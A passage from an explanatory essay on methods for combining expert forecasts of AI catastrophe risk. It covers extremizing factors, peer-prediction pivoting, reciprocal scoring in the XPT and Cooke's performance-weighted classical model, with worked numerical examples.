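1. Collect resolved questions and everyone's forecasts on them.
2. Choose an average and a baseline, and calculate the aggregate for every question with many values of d.
3. Score each set of aggregates and keep the value of d with the best score.
4. Test that value on questions that played no part in choosing it.

The two calibrated forecasters described earlier make a convenient example. One always said 20%, and the other said either 60% or 10%. Extremizing the geometric mean of their odds gives these Brier scores:

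| d | Baseline of 20% | Baseline of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| 1.5 | 0.123 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.161 |

The best extremizing factor is 2 with a baseline of 20%, the rate at which the events happened, but about 1.05 with a baseline of 50%. An analyst who used the 50% baseline would conclude that extremizing is useless. A factor fitted with one baseline therefore can't be used with another.

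Knowing which factor scores best also doesn't tell us why it works. One of these forecasters knows nothing beyond the baseline, so averaging halves the other's distance from it. A factor of 2 restores that distance, even though the two don't have separate evidence to add up.

Testing on other questions matters because the factor that works best on one set does so partly by luck. Satopää and colleagues, who developed the partial-information model, warn that extremizing methods chosen only for their past performance are prone to overfitting in this way. A common safeguard is to split the questions into ten parts, fit the method on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. If a crowd's habits change over time, it is safer to fit the factor on older questions and test it on newer ones.

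### What the geopolitical tournaments found

The best-known factors come from the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) analyzed the 69 geopolitical questions mentioned earlier. Their method multiplies the average log odds by a single factor, which pushes the geometric mean of odds further from 50%. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a summary of the research, the method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and two more elaborate methods. The best factor was between 1.16 and 3.92.

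That range is too wide to help much in choosing a factor. For the hypothetical panel of five, whose geometric mean of odds is 2.2%, the lower factor gives 1.2% and the upper one gives about 1 in 2.8 million.

In another 2014 paper from the project, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons why averages of probabilities need extremizing. One is that the probability scale ends at 0% and 100%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two people misjudge it by 2 in log odds, in opposite directions. They say 99.3% and 72%. Their mean is only 86%, because the person who erred upward had little room to do so. The median of a large group with symmetrical errors avoids this problem. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so the geometric mean of odds also avoids it and gives 95% here.

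The same errors around 5% would produce answers of 0.7% and 28%, with a mean of 14%. The gap between 5% and 14% resembles the one between the 2023 ESPAI's median of 5% and mean of 16.2% for extinction. If AI researchers' answers differ mainly because of random error, Baron's argument favors using the median over the mean, but not lowering the median.

Baron's other reason applies to all of these averages. A sensible forecaster who knows they have seen only part of the evidence will stay closer to the baseline than someone who has seen all of it.

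Well-informed people need less adjustment, presumably because they are missing less of the evidence. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, studied 2,365 people's forecasts on 166 events. Participants rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5, and the model estimated how far each group's log odds were from where they should have been. If a group's log odds are typically only half as far from zero (a probability of 50%) as they should be, the right factor is 2. In the tournaments, people who rated themselves as more expert needed smaller factors, as did superforecaster teams.

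Participants gave themselves one of the top two expertise ratings only about 10% of the time. A factor fitted to such a crowd is probably too large for a panel of specialists, even on the same questions.

### A factor from theory

An analyst without past forecasts needs a rule for choosing d that works tolerably well however the experts' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) found one in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* for an analyst who knows the baseline and takes the ordinary average of the experts' estimates. They imagine an adversary who sees the analyst's rule and then arranges the experts' evidence to make the rule perform as badly as possible.

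They measure success by comparing the aggregate with the estimate of someone who has all the experts' evidence. That person's squared error would on average be smaller than the error from simply stating the baseline. The guarantee is the share of this improvement that the aggregate is sure to achieve. For k experts, they use the factor

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1),

which approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the panel grows.

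| Experts | d | Guarantee for the plain average | Guarantee after extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 71% | 76% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 34% | 41% |
| 100 | 1.72 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The factor stays small because it is a compromise between two cases. The adversary can make the experts' evidence identical or independent, and a factor suited to one case would fail badly in the other.

The guarantee also requires the experts' evidence to have diminishing returns, a condition Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes. Roughly, revealing one more expert's evidence to everyone must not make it harder for one group of experts to predict what another group believes. The two random bits that are informative only in combination violate this condition.

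The guarantee is weak for large panels. An analyst with 100 experts is guaranteed only 2.6% of the possible improvement, although the actual result will usually be much better. The 1.73 is therefore not an estimate of how much evidence real experts share.

Applying the rule directly to small probabilities can also produce impossible answers. The hypothetical panel's mean is 13.2%, and the factor for five experts is 1.53. With a baseline of 1%, the extremized mean is 19.7%, but with a baseline of 50% it is −6.3%. Extremizing in log odds avoids this problem, but Neyman and Roughgarden didn't prove their guarantee for log odds.

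### The test on Metaculus

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, nevertheless tried the factor on log odds, using 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. These are the scores when recent forecasts count for more:

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, with the d that fitted best (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
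| The same, with the theoretical d and a baseline of 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| The same, with the theoretical d and a baseline of 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The theoretical factor did almost exactly as well as the factor Sevilla had fitted to the same questions. This is encouraging because the theoretical factor could not have overfit them.

Moving the baseline from 50% to 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", improved the Brier score by as much again. The move also reverses the direction of some adjustments. With a factor of 1.73, an aggregate of 40% falls to 33% if the baseline is 50%, but rises to 43% if the baseline is 36%. Sevilla calls the comparison slightly misleading because he calculated the 36% from the outcomes of the questions being scored, which a forecaster couldn't have known in advance. The share appeared fairly stable over time, so an estimate from earlier questions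 might have worked nearly as well.

The results also suggest that, of Baron's reasons, missing evidence mattered more on Metaculus than the ends of the probability scale. The best factor for the mean of the probabilities was 1.60, only slightly larger than the 1.55 for the geometric mean of odds. If the ends of the scale had caused most of the problem, the mean should have needed a much larger correction. However, a general habit of caution would produce the same pattern as missing evidence.

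Critics of extremizing argue that it makes less sense when forecasters can see one another's numbers. Suppose one person sees a coin from the basket land heads and says 2/3. A second person sees that answer, watches a separate flip land heads, and says 4/5. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 74%, and reaching the correct 4/5 requires a factor of only 1.33, compared with 2 if neither had seen the other's answer. The objection is even stronger for betting markets, where the price already combines what many traders know.

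Metaculus users also became better calibrated over the years, so an extremizing factor fitted to the site's whole history may be too large for new questions. One critic repeatedly refitted the factor to the latest 100 resolved questions and applied it to later ones. On the most recent 200 or so questions, the extremized forecasts scored only slightly better than the median and the plain geometric mean of odds.

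Neyman, commenting on Sevilla's results, thought analysts should ultimately derive the factor from data. He also suspected they should extremize less when the experts' answers are close together, because similar answers suggest shared evidence. For AI risk, that rule has the same weakness as the partial-information model, since both treat differences in judgment as differences in evidence.

### When the factor should be below 1

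Sometimes the best estimate is closer to the baseline than the average forecast is. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, call moving the average toward the baseline anti-extremizing. They define extremizing and anti-extremizing relative to the baseline, not 50%.

One of their examples shows how shared evidence can make anti-extremizing correct even when everyone is calibrated. Two lenders estimate the chance that a new borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, so the baseline is 50%. Each has seen two past loans, one known only to that lender and one known to both. The first lender saw two defaults and estimates 75%, while the second saw one and estimates 50%.

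The mean is 62.5%, but someone who had seen all three loans would know of two defaults and say 60%. The mean is too high because it gives too much weight to the default that both lenders saw. On the probability scale, the correct factor for the mean's distance from 50% is 0.8. If both lenders had said 75%, that would mean all three loans had defaulted, and the right answer would be 80%, a factor of 1.2. The same panel, with the same pattern of shared evidence, can therefore need different factors on different questions.

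Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method by combining three statistical models' predictions on two datasets. One had about a million US mortgages, 8.5% of which defaulted, and the other had about 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were bad purchases. The method moved the prediction further from the base rate than the mean about 80% of the time, and closer to it (anti-extremizing) in the rest. It had the best log score on both datasets, but only by a little. On the mortgages it scored 0.2327, against 0.2347 for the plain mean and 0.2329 for extremized log odds. The models had also been trained on thousands of past outcomes, while no human panel on AI risk has had such outcomes to learn from.

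### Bias, information and noise

Error in people's judgments is a better reason to consider a factor below 1 for AI risk. In 2021, Satopää's team proposed a model that divides forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to answer too high or too low, partial information means the forecaster lacks some relevant evidence, and noise is the influence of irrelevant things that the forecaster mistakes for evidence. In the model, forecasters don't realize that their judgments contain noise, so they don't correct for it.

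*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information scattered among the forecasters. Averaging treats all disagreement as noise, so it loses useful information when people disagree because they know different things. Extremizing can recover some of that information, but it also magnifies any noise that remains after averaging.

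The remaining noise depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose that everyone on a panel has the same relevant evidence, which covers 30% of what will decide the event, and that irrelevant influences make their judgments vary just as much as this evidence does. The following factors come from the model's equations, with a baseline of 50% and averages taken on a scale similar to log odds:

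| Forecasters | All noise is individual | Half of the noise is common to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Individual noise cancels out in a large panel, so it gives no reason to pull the average back toward the baseline. But noise that the experts share remains, however many people answer. If thousands of AI researchers have watched the same alarming demonstration and read too much into it, their average will be too far from the baseline. A misleading source that reassured them all would cause a similar error in the other direction.

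Noise can make people underconfident as well as overconfident. In the model, irrelevant influences can offset the real evidence and leave a forecaster too close to the baseline. A factor below 1 is correct only if the errors that remain after averaging push people too far from the baseline.

Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, adjusted expert answers in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). For six events, it published the experts' median answers alongside "calibrated expert forecasts", which it produced by applying what it calls a pessimism calibration. Judging by its name, the calibration corrects for bias, which is different from anti-extremizing, where forecasts are pulled toward a baseline from both sides. A bias correction that subtracted 1 from every forecast's log odds, for instance, would lower a 60% forecast to 36% and a 5% forecast to 1.9%.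 Anti-extremizing with a factor of 0.5 and a baseline of 10% would lower the 60% forecast to 29% but raise the 5% forecast to 7%. Bright Line Watch's adjustment is therefore a precedent for correcting experts who are too pessimistic, but not clearly for anti-extremizing.

### Why these factors don't transfer to AI risk

Organizers of AI surveys can't fit an adjustment factor to their questions about catastrophe because no AI catastrophe has resolved any of them. They could fit one to short-term questions about AI, such as the 38 resolved questions from the XPT. But the most worried participants' forecasts were unusually extreme only for the long run, so a factor that suits their short-run forecasts could be wrong for their forecasts of extinction.

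The tournament's questions also covered a different range of probabilities. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. The same factor changes small probabilities proportionally much more. With a factor of 1.73 and a baseline of 50%, 30% becomes 19%, which is a typical adjustment for the tournament. The AI researchers' median of 5% becomes 0.6%, and the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 0.0065%, a 58-fold reduction. Success on the tournament's questions provides almost no evidence that this last adjustment is sensible.

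Most surveys also collect only one answer from each person on each question. In a long tournament, analysts can compare people's forecasts with outcomes over hundreds of questions and estimate how much of their disagreement is noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues say that when each person gives a single answer, an analyst can estimate only a minimum level of noise, because extreme disagreement is impossible without some noise. Bias is even harder to detect, since measuring it requires knowing how often the event happens.

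The partial-information model implies that panels should need more extremizing when they are large, expert and diverse, and less when the members collaborate, use the same resources or face a difficult problem. AI researchers are numerous and expert, but they follow the same public debate about an exceptionally difficult question. Using the model to determine which effect is larger requires an estimate of how much the researchers' evidence overlaps.

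A reader of Sevilla's post suggested asking two groups to forecast. People trained in calibration but with little knowledge of the subject would provide the baseline, and experts would provide the evidence. This could work only if the first group answered before hearing the experts' arguments. In the XPT, the superforecasters had spent months hearing those arguments, so their forecast of 0.38% already took the evidence into account. Using it as the baseline, with a factor of 1.73, would raise the AI experts' forecast from 3% to 12%. The more skeptical the superforecasters were of the experts' arguments, the higher the result would be.

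### What an analyst can report

Without better evidence, the main estimate for AI risk should use d = 1, and the analyst should show how much other factors would change it. A range from 0.6 to 1.73 is reasonable for illustration. The low end matches the example of a large panel with common noise, and the high end is the theoretical limit for large panels. Neither is an estimate for AI researchers. For the hypothetical panel, the results are:

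| Baseline | d = 0.6 | d = 1 | d = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 18% |

Leaving d at 1 makes the baseline irrelevant, which helps when nobody agrees on one. But it assumes that any separate evidence and any overconfidence roughly cancel out. An analyst who chooses another factor should explain whether it corrects for missing evidence, noise or bias, and should fix both d and the baseline before looking at the answers. Someone who chooses them afterward could use the same five answers to support either 0.6% or 18%.

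## Asking respondents to predict one another's answers

An analyst who extremizes by a fixed factor has to assume the factor and the baseline. A second survey question can sometimes supply both, without any record of respondents' past accuracy. After giving their own probability, each respondent estimates the average of everyone else's answers.

The method works because people draw on different parts of what they know when they give their own answer and when they predict others' answers. Someone who has seen an unpublished test result will let it affect their own answer but expect it to affect their colleagues' answers less. If the average answer is higher than respondents predicted, private evidence has probably raised the answers, and the average still gives that evidence too little weight.

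### A model with one shared signal

Suppose a large panel of engineers estimates how often a new pump fails in its first year. They have all read a report on 60 pumps, 3 of which failed. Each engineer has also tracked 40 pumps that no colleague knows about. The true failure rate is 20%, so the report is misleading. An engineer's best estimate is

own answer = (1 − w) × s + w × t,

where s is the shared signal (5%), t is the failure rate among the engineer's own pumps, and w is the weight on private evidence. The engineer's own pumps are 40 of the 100 they know about, so w is 0.4. The private rates average 20%, which makes the average answer 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. A bigger panel doesn't help, because every new engineer brings the same report along with their own 40 pumps. Someone with all the data would count the report once, and it would hardly matter.

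To predict the others' average, an engineer has to guess what their colleagues' pumps did. The best guess is the engineer's own estimate of the failure rate, so

prediction of others = (1 − w) × s + w × own answer.

If the panel divides evenly into five groups, the answers might look like this:

| Failures among own 40 pumps | Own answer | Prediction of others' average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (10%) | 7% | 5.8% |
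| 6 (15%) | 9% | 6.6% |
| 8 (20%) | 11% | 7.4% |
| 10 (25%) | 13% | 8.2% |
| 12 (30%) | 15% | 9.0% |
| Average | 11% | 7.4% |

An analyst who sees only the last two columns can recover the true rate:

1. Fit a straight line that gives the prediction of others from the person's own answer. Its slope is 0.4 and its intercept is 3%.
2. The slope is w. The intercept is (1 − w) × s, so the shared signal is 3%/0.6 = 5%.
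3. The average answer is the intercept plus w times the true rate. Solving 11% = 3% + 0.4 × true rate gives 20%.

The result is higher than any respondent's answer. It amounts to extremizing on the probability scale, with the shared signal as the baseline and a factor of 1/w, which is 2.5 here.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone starts from the same prior opinion and has the same shared evidence.
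- Private signals are independent of one another once the true value is fixed, and they are right on average.
- Private signals are equally informative, and the respondents know how much weight their colleagues give them. The analyst doesn't need to know.
- People combine their evidence correctly, the right combination is a weighted average, and they report both answers honestly.
- The panel is large enough for the errors in private signals to cancel out.

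The third assumption can be relaxed a little. If only half of the engineers had tracked any pumps, and everyone knew this, the average answer would be 8% and the slope 0.2, but the same steps would still give 20%. Noise is harder to deal with. If careless answers lowered the slope from 0.4 to 0.1 while both averages stayed the same, the estimate would rise to 47%.

### Pivoting, weighting and surprise

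Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, introduced pivoting, which moves the average answer away from the average prediction of others' answers. The full correction for the engineers is 1/w times the gap between the two averages, or 2.5 × 3.6 = 9 percentage points. Because w is hard to estimate, they also proposed a minimal pivot, which moves the average by the gap itself and gives 14.6% here. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, moves the average by twice the gap, which gives 18.2%. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd that fits the model, a move of up to twice the gap never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average, regardless of how many people have private evidence or how strong it is.

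Palley and Satopää, in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, instead give some people's answers more weight. They choose weights that bring the weighted average of people's predictions of the average answer as close as possible to the actual average, then apply those weights to people's own answers. For the engineers, any weights that made the two averages equal would give a combined estimate of 20%, but some of the weights would have to be negative because nobody predicted an average as high as 11%.

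*Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker) presents the surprising overshoot method, which picks one of the panel's answers. In the model, anyone whose prediction of others' answers is above the actual average must also have given an answer above the true value. If 30% of the predictions are too high, the analyst picks the answer that 30% of respondents exceeded. None of the engineers' predictions exceeded 11%, so the method gives their highest answer, 15%. The result always stays within the range of the panel's answers, which limits the error when the model is wrong but also prevents the method from reaching 20%.

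*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes the "surprisingly popular" rule for questions with a fixed set of answers. The rule selects the answer that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose 60% of a group answer "yes" when asked whether Los Angeles is the capital of California, and on average they expect 85% of people to agree. The other 40% know that it isn't, but they know the mistake is common, so they expect 60% to make it. Across the whole group, the average prediction is 75% "yes" and 25% "no". Because 40% actually answer "no", the rule selects "no", which is correct even though most people answered "yes".

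The rule is poorly suited to estimating the probability of a rare event. If 8% of a panel voted that AI will cause human extinction and the panel had predicted 4%, the rule would select extinction. An organizer could instead ask whether the risk is at least 10%. About 47% of the AI researchers who answered the main extinction question in 2023 gave a probability of at least 10%, so the rule would select "yes" if they had expected fewer than 47% of their colleagues to do so.

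### How much the second question helped

Rilling compared the methods on 12 sets of data from earlier experiments, most with between about 50 and 125 people per question. The table shows how much each method reduced the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) relative to the plain mean in six of them:

| Task | Minimal pivot | Peer-prediction weights | Surprising overshoot | Neutral pivot |
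|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coins, everyone sees private flips | 29% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Biased coins, only some see private flips | 16% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| Biased coins, some see the same extra flips | 8% | 7% | 13% | 8% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| Basketball games, round of 16 | 2% | 3% | −0.5% | 3% |
| General knowledge, hardest level | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |

The gains were largest when the experimenters had built the model's assumptions into the task. In those experiments, participants estimated how often a biased coin lands heads after seeing some flips shown to everyone and, in most cases, some shown only to them. On questions about the real world, the methods usually helped, but much less. The neutral pivot had the lowest error in eight of the 12 sets but did poorly in groups of about five people.

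In the third row, the people with extra evidence had all seen the same extra flips, so their "private" signals weren't independent and any misleading flips misled all of them. None of the four improvements was statistically significant. AI safety researchers who have read the same papers share evidence in a similar way.

Peker tested surprising overshoot on 48 of the coins with 685 participants, on 500 science statements with 459, and on 50 statements about state capitals with 89. On the coins, it had the lowest average error of any method in groups of more than about 30 people. On the true-or-false statements, it did best when people disagreed widely. When nearly everyone gives a similar answer, the method can only select from those answers, so it can't correct a shared mistake by much.

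Pivoting works less well for small probabilities. In the online supplement to their paper, Palley and Soll report that the minimal pivot helped most with coins that were close to fair and least with coins that nearly always landed on one side. They suspect that some participants assumed coins are usually fair, which pulled both their own estimates and their predictions of others' estimates toward 50%. Pivoting can also produce negative probabilities. If a panel's average answer is 1% and its members expected an average of 3%, the minimal pivot gives −1%.

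### Rewarding people for the group's accuracy

Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, doesn't ask experts to predict one another's answers. Each expert gives one answer and is paid according to the accuracy of the group's average rather than their own answer. An expert who knows that the others rely on shared evidence can then improve the average by exaggerating their answer in the direction of their private evidence.

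Suppose an expert and four other people have all seen a coin land heads in 6 of 10 flips, and only the expert has seen 10 more flips, 7 of them heads. The expert's best estimate is 65%, but the others will say 60%. To bring the group's average to 65%, the expert has to say 85%.

Peker tried this with 321 students, who each made predictions about ten coins. The other members of each student's group were computer programs that repeated the shared evidence, as the students knew. Students paid for the group's accuracy moved further toward their private evidence than students paid for their own, by an average of 4.5 percentage points in groups of 5, 6.5 points in groups of 10 and 3.8 points in groups of 30. They understood which way to move, but most didn't move far enough. In larger groups the ideal answer was often impossible. For example, if the shared flips suggested 30% and the private flips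 suggested 60%, a student in a group of 10 would have had to answer 180%.

A second experiment, with groups of people, compared this scheme with a contest that gives a prize only to the most accurate expert. Contests can also encourage people to stress what only they know, because doing so sets them apart from their rivals, but the contest had no significant effect in groups of 10. Paying experts for the group's accuracy did make them exaggerate.

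The scheme would be hard to use in a survey about AI risk. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, and each respondent would have too little influence. If one of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the 2023 extinction question had changed their answer from 5% to 100%, the mean would have risen by only 0.07 percentage points. The resulting answers would also no longer describe what the researchers believe.

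### Predictions of other forecasters in the XPT

The XPT had participants predict one another's forecasts for a different reason, which was to reward careful answers to questions the organizers couldn't score for decades. They used a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Forecasters with good records work in two separate groups, and each earns more the closer they come to the other group's median forecast.

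Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known outcomes. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, the researchers had skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They could not score these estimates against outcomes, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

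Reciprocal scoring has the opposite effect from pivoting because it rewards people for relying on shared evidence. If the engineers were paid for predicting their colleagues' answers, their average would be 7.4% instead of 11%. If they expected their colleagues to respond to the same incentive, their average would fall to 3% + 0.4 × 7.4%, or about 6%. Repeating this reasoning brings everyone to 5%, the figure in the misleading report.

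Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may ignore private information, and suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. Suppose a forecaster has read an obscure article, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all 50 miss it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. This argument works well for evidence that can be found and passed on, such as an article, but is less convincing for the kind of experience that XPT participants struggled to convey to each other.

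In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth for this skill, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts also gave much lower figures than experts as a whole, often by a factor of about ten. The ranking is relative, so even the top fifth's predictions of other people's forecasts could have been far off.

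The people who best predicted the other side's answers worried less, but this doesn't show that they were right, because people tend to expect others to agree with them. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% can easily guess that superforecasters gave a similar figure without knowing anything special about AI. People who predicted others well also tended to do better on short-range questions. That is a more independent reason to trust them, though it may not apply to forecasts for 2100.

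### Whether the method suits AI risk

Forecasters of AI risk share a lot of evidence. The background material for the XPT's question about AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant recalled that roughly an eighth of their group had used Carlsmith's six-step calculation with their own numbers. Averaging such answers is likely to give too much weight to a few well-known sources, which is the problem these methods were designed to solve.

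But like the partial-information model, these methods treat every disagreement as a difference in evidence, even when it comes only from different priors. A panel might be split evenly between skeptics who say 0.1% and expect an average of 5%, and concerned members who say 25% and expect 15%. The line through these answers has a slope of 0.4, like the engineers' line, and the method raises the panel's average from 12.6% to 19%. If the camps differ only in their priors, there is no reason to prefer 19%.

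Respondents also need a reasonable idea of what their colleagues think. Many AI researchers have probably never discussed extinction with more than a few colleagues, and the published median of 5% may be the only figure they know. If they gave that figure when asked for their colleagues' average, the actual mean of 16.2% would become a minimal pivot of 27.4% and a neutral pivot of 38.6%, only because respondents had confused a median with a mean.

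If all respondents have seen everyone's answers, their predictions of one another's answers will have the same average as the answers themselves. The gap between the two averages is then zero, so pivoting returns the plain mean, however much evidence the respondents share. Organizers should therefore ask for these predictions before any discussion and before publishing results. LEAP's question about which scenario panelists will choose in 2030 can't replace these predictions, because it concerns a future vote, not the probabilities that colleagues hold now.

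Even when a question may never resolve, organizers can score respondents' predictions of one another's answers as soon as the survey closes, and pay people for getting them right. But unless the question resolves, they can't check whether pivoting improved the result. Rilling calculated the best size of pivot in hindsight for each of the 12 data sets, and it ranged from 1.5 to 7.8 times the gap. Organizers of a survey about extinction can't find out whether the right value lies in that range, or where.

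Adding the second question to ESPAI or LEAP would still be worthwhile, because it would take little extra effort and both surveys also include questions about the next few years. If pivoting consistently beat the plain mean on those questions, that would be some reason to try it on the long-range ones. Until then, the average prediction of others' answers is more useful published beside the average answer than used to correct it. A large gap between the two would be a good reason to ask respondents what they think they know that their colleagues don't.

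## Weighting respondents by their record

An organizer can also ask everyone some questions with known answers and give more weight to the people who do well on them, a method called performance weighting. It helps only if skill on the test questions carries over to the questions about AI, which is hard to check when those concern the rest of the century.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University began developing in the 1980s. Researchers have since used it to forecast volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and the melting of ice sheets. It relies on seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analyst knows but the experts don't. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the steps:

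1. For each question, every expert gives three values: one that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
2. The three values mark off four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst finds the actual shares sₖ over N seed questions, compares them with the expected shares pₖ, and calculates T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).
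3. The calibration score C is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
4. The information score I is higher the narrower the expert's ranges are, compared with a flat distribution that covers everyone's answers.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.
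6. The combined forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' distributions, a linear pool.

Suppose there are ten seed questions. Gita's true values fall in the four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, so her C is 0.83. Hugo's fall in them 3, 2, 3 and 2 times. Half of the true values are therefore outside his ranges, which should contain 90% of them, and his C is 0.014. Even if Hugo's information score is twice Gita's, she gets 97% of the weight.

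Weights this lopsided occur in practice. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated how likely various patients were to die within 30 days. Two surgical residents did so much better than the others on 14 seed questions that together they received 93% of the weight. As a result, every combined estimate fell, and the range across patients shifted from 21–63% to 12–51%.

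The effect on an estimate of AI risk could be larger still. On the hypothetical panel of five, the plain mean is 13.2%. Splitting 93% of the weight between the people who said 1% and 5% would give 4.2%, while splitting it between the people who said 10% and 50% would give 28%.

### Comparisons with equal weights

In early comparisons, Cooke's method outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 experiments. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons used the method's own score, on the same seed questions that had determined the weights.

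Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, ran a fairer test on 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated weights from about 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. But the score was still calibration times information (C × I), and the whole gain came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

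They also checked how close the forecasts came to the truth. When an analyst averaged only the experts' middle values, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as with an equally weighted average of the experts' full distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the experts' ranges, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. An organizer who can't find good seed questions can still get most of the improvement by asking for ranges and weighting the experts equally.

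Experts do seem to differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times per study to see how well panels would score if good performance were just luck. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would produce that result in two or three.

It is much harder to tell which experts have the skill. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers recalculated the weights for every choice of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and depending on the choice of questions, seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it. Bolger and Rowe, whose criticism appears in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), think ten seed questions are too few to establish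 whether someone is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

Experts also tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) looked at where the truth fell within each expert's distribution in the ice-sheet study. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. When the answer to a question surprised one expert, it usually surprised the others too, and no set of positive weights can correct an error that all the experts share.

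Shared surprises also distort the weights. Calleo shows that if the answers to the seed questions share a cause, such as one economy or one war, a single unexpected event can make a perfectly calibrated expert look badly calibrated. In simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The problem is probably worse for AI, because nearly every question about benchmarks depends on the same pace of progress.

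The choice of score also affects how much weight each expert gets. Nane and Cooke compare two weather forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains 1% of the time when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, and 99% of the time when it is above 50%. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score (0.09 against 0.17, where lower is better), but the classical model would give that forecaster almost no weight. Nane and Cooke see this as a fault in the Brier score, but someone who knew both records would rather hear from the second forecaster, whose "45%" reliably means that it will stay dry.

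### Who has been right about AI

The XPT comes closest to a direct contest, since superforecasters and experts answered the same questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests:

| Test | Superforecasters' probability for the actual outcome | Domain experts' probability |
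|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Both also overestimated progress in green technology, but there the experts were further off. Experts predicted that renewable hydrogen would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. So the experts' better results on AI may partly reflect a general expectation that technology will advance quickly.

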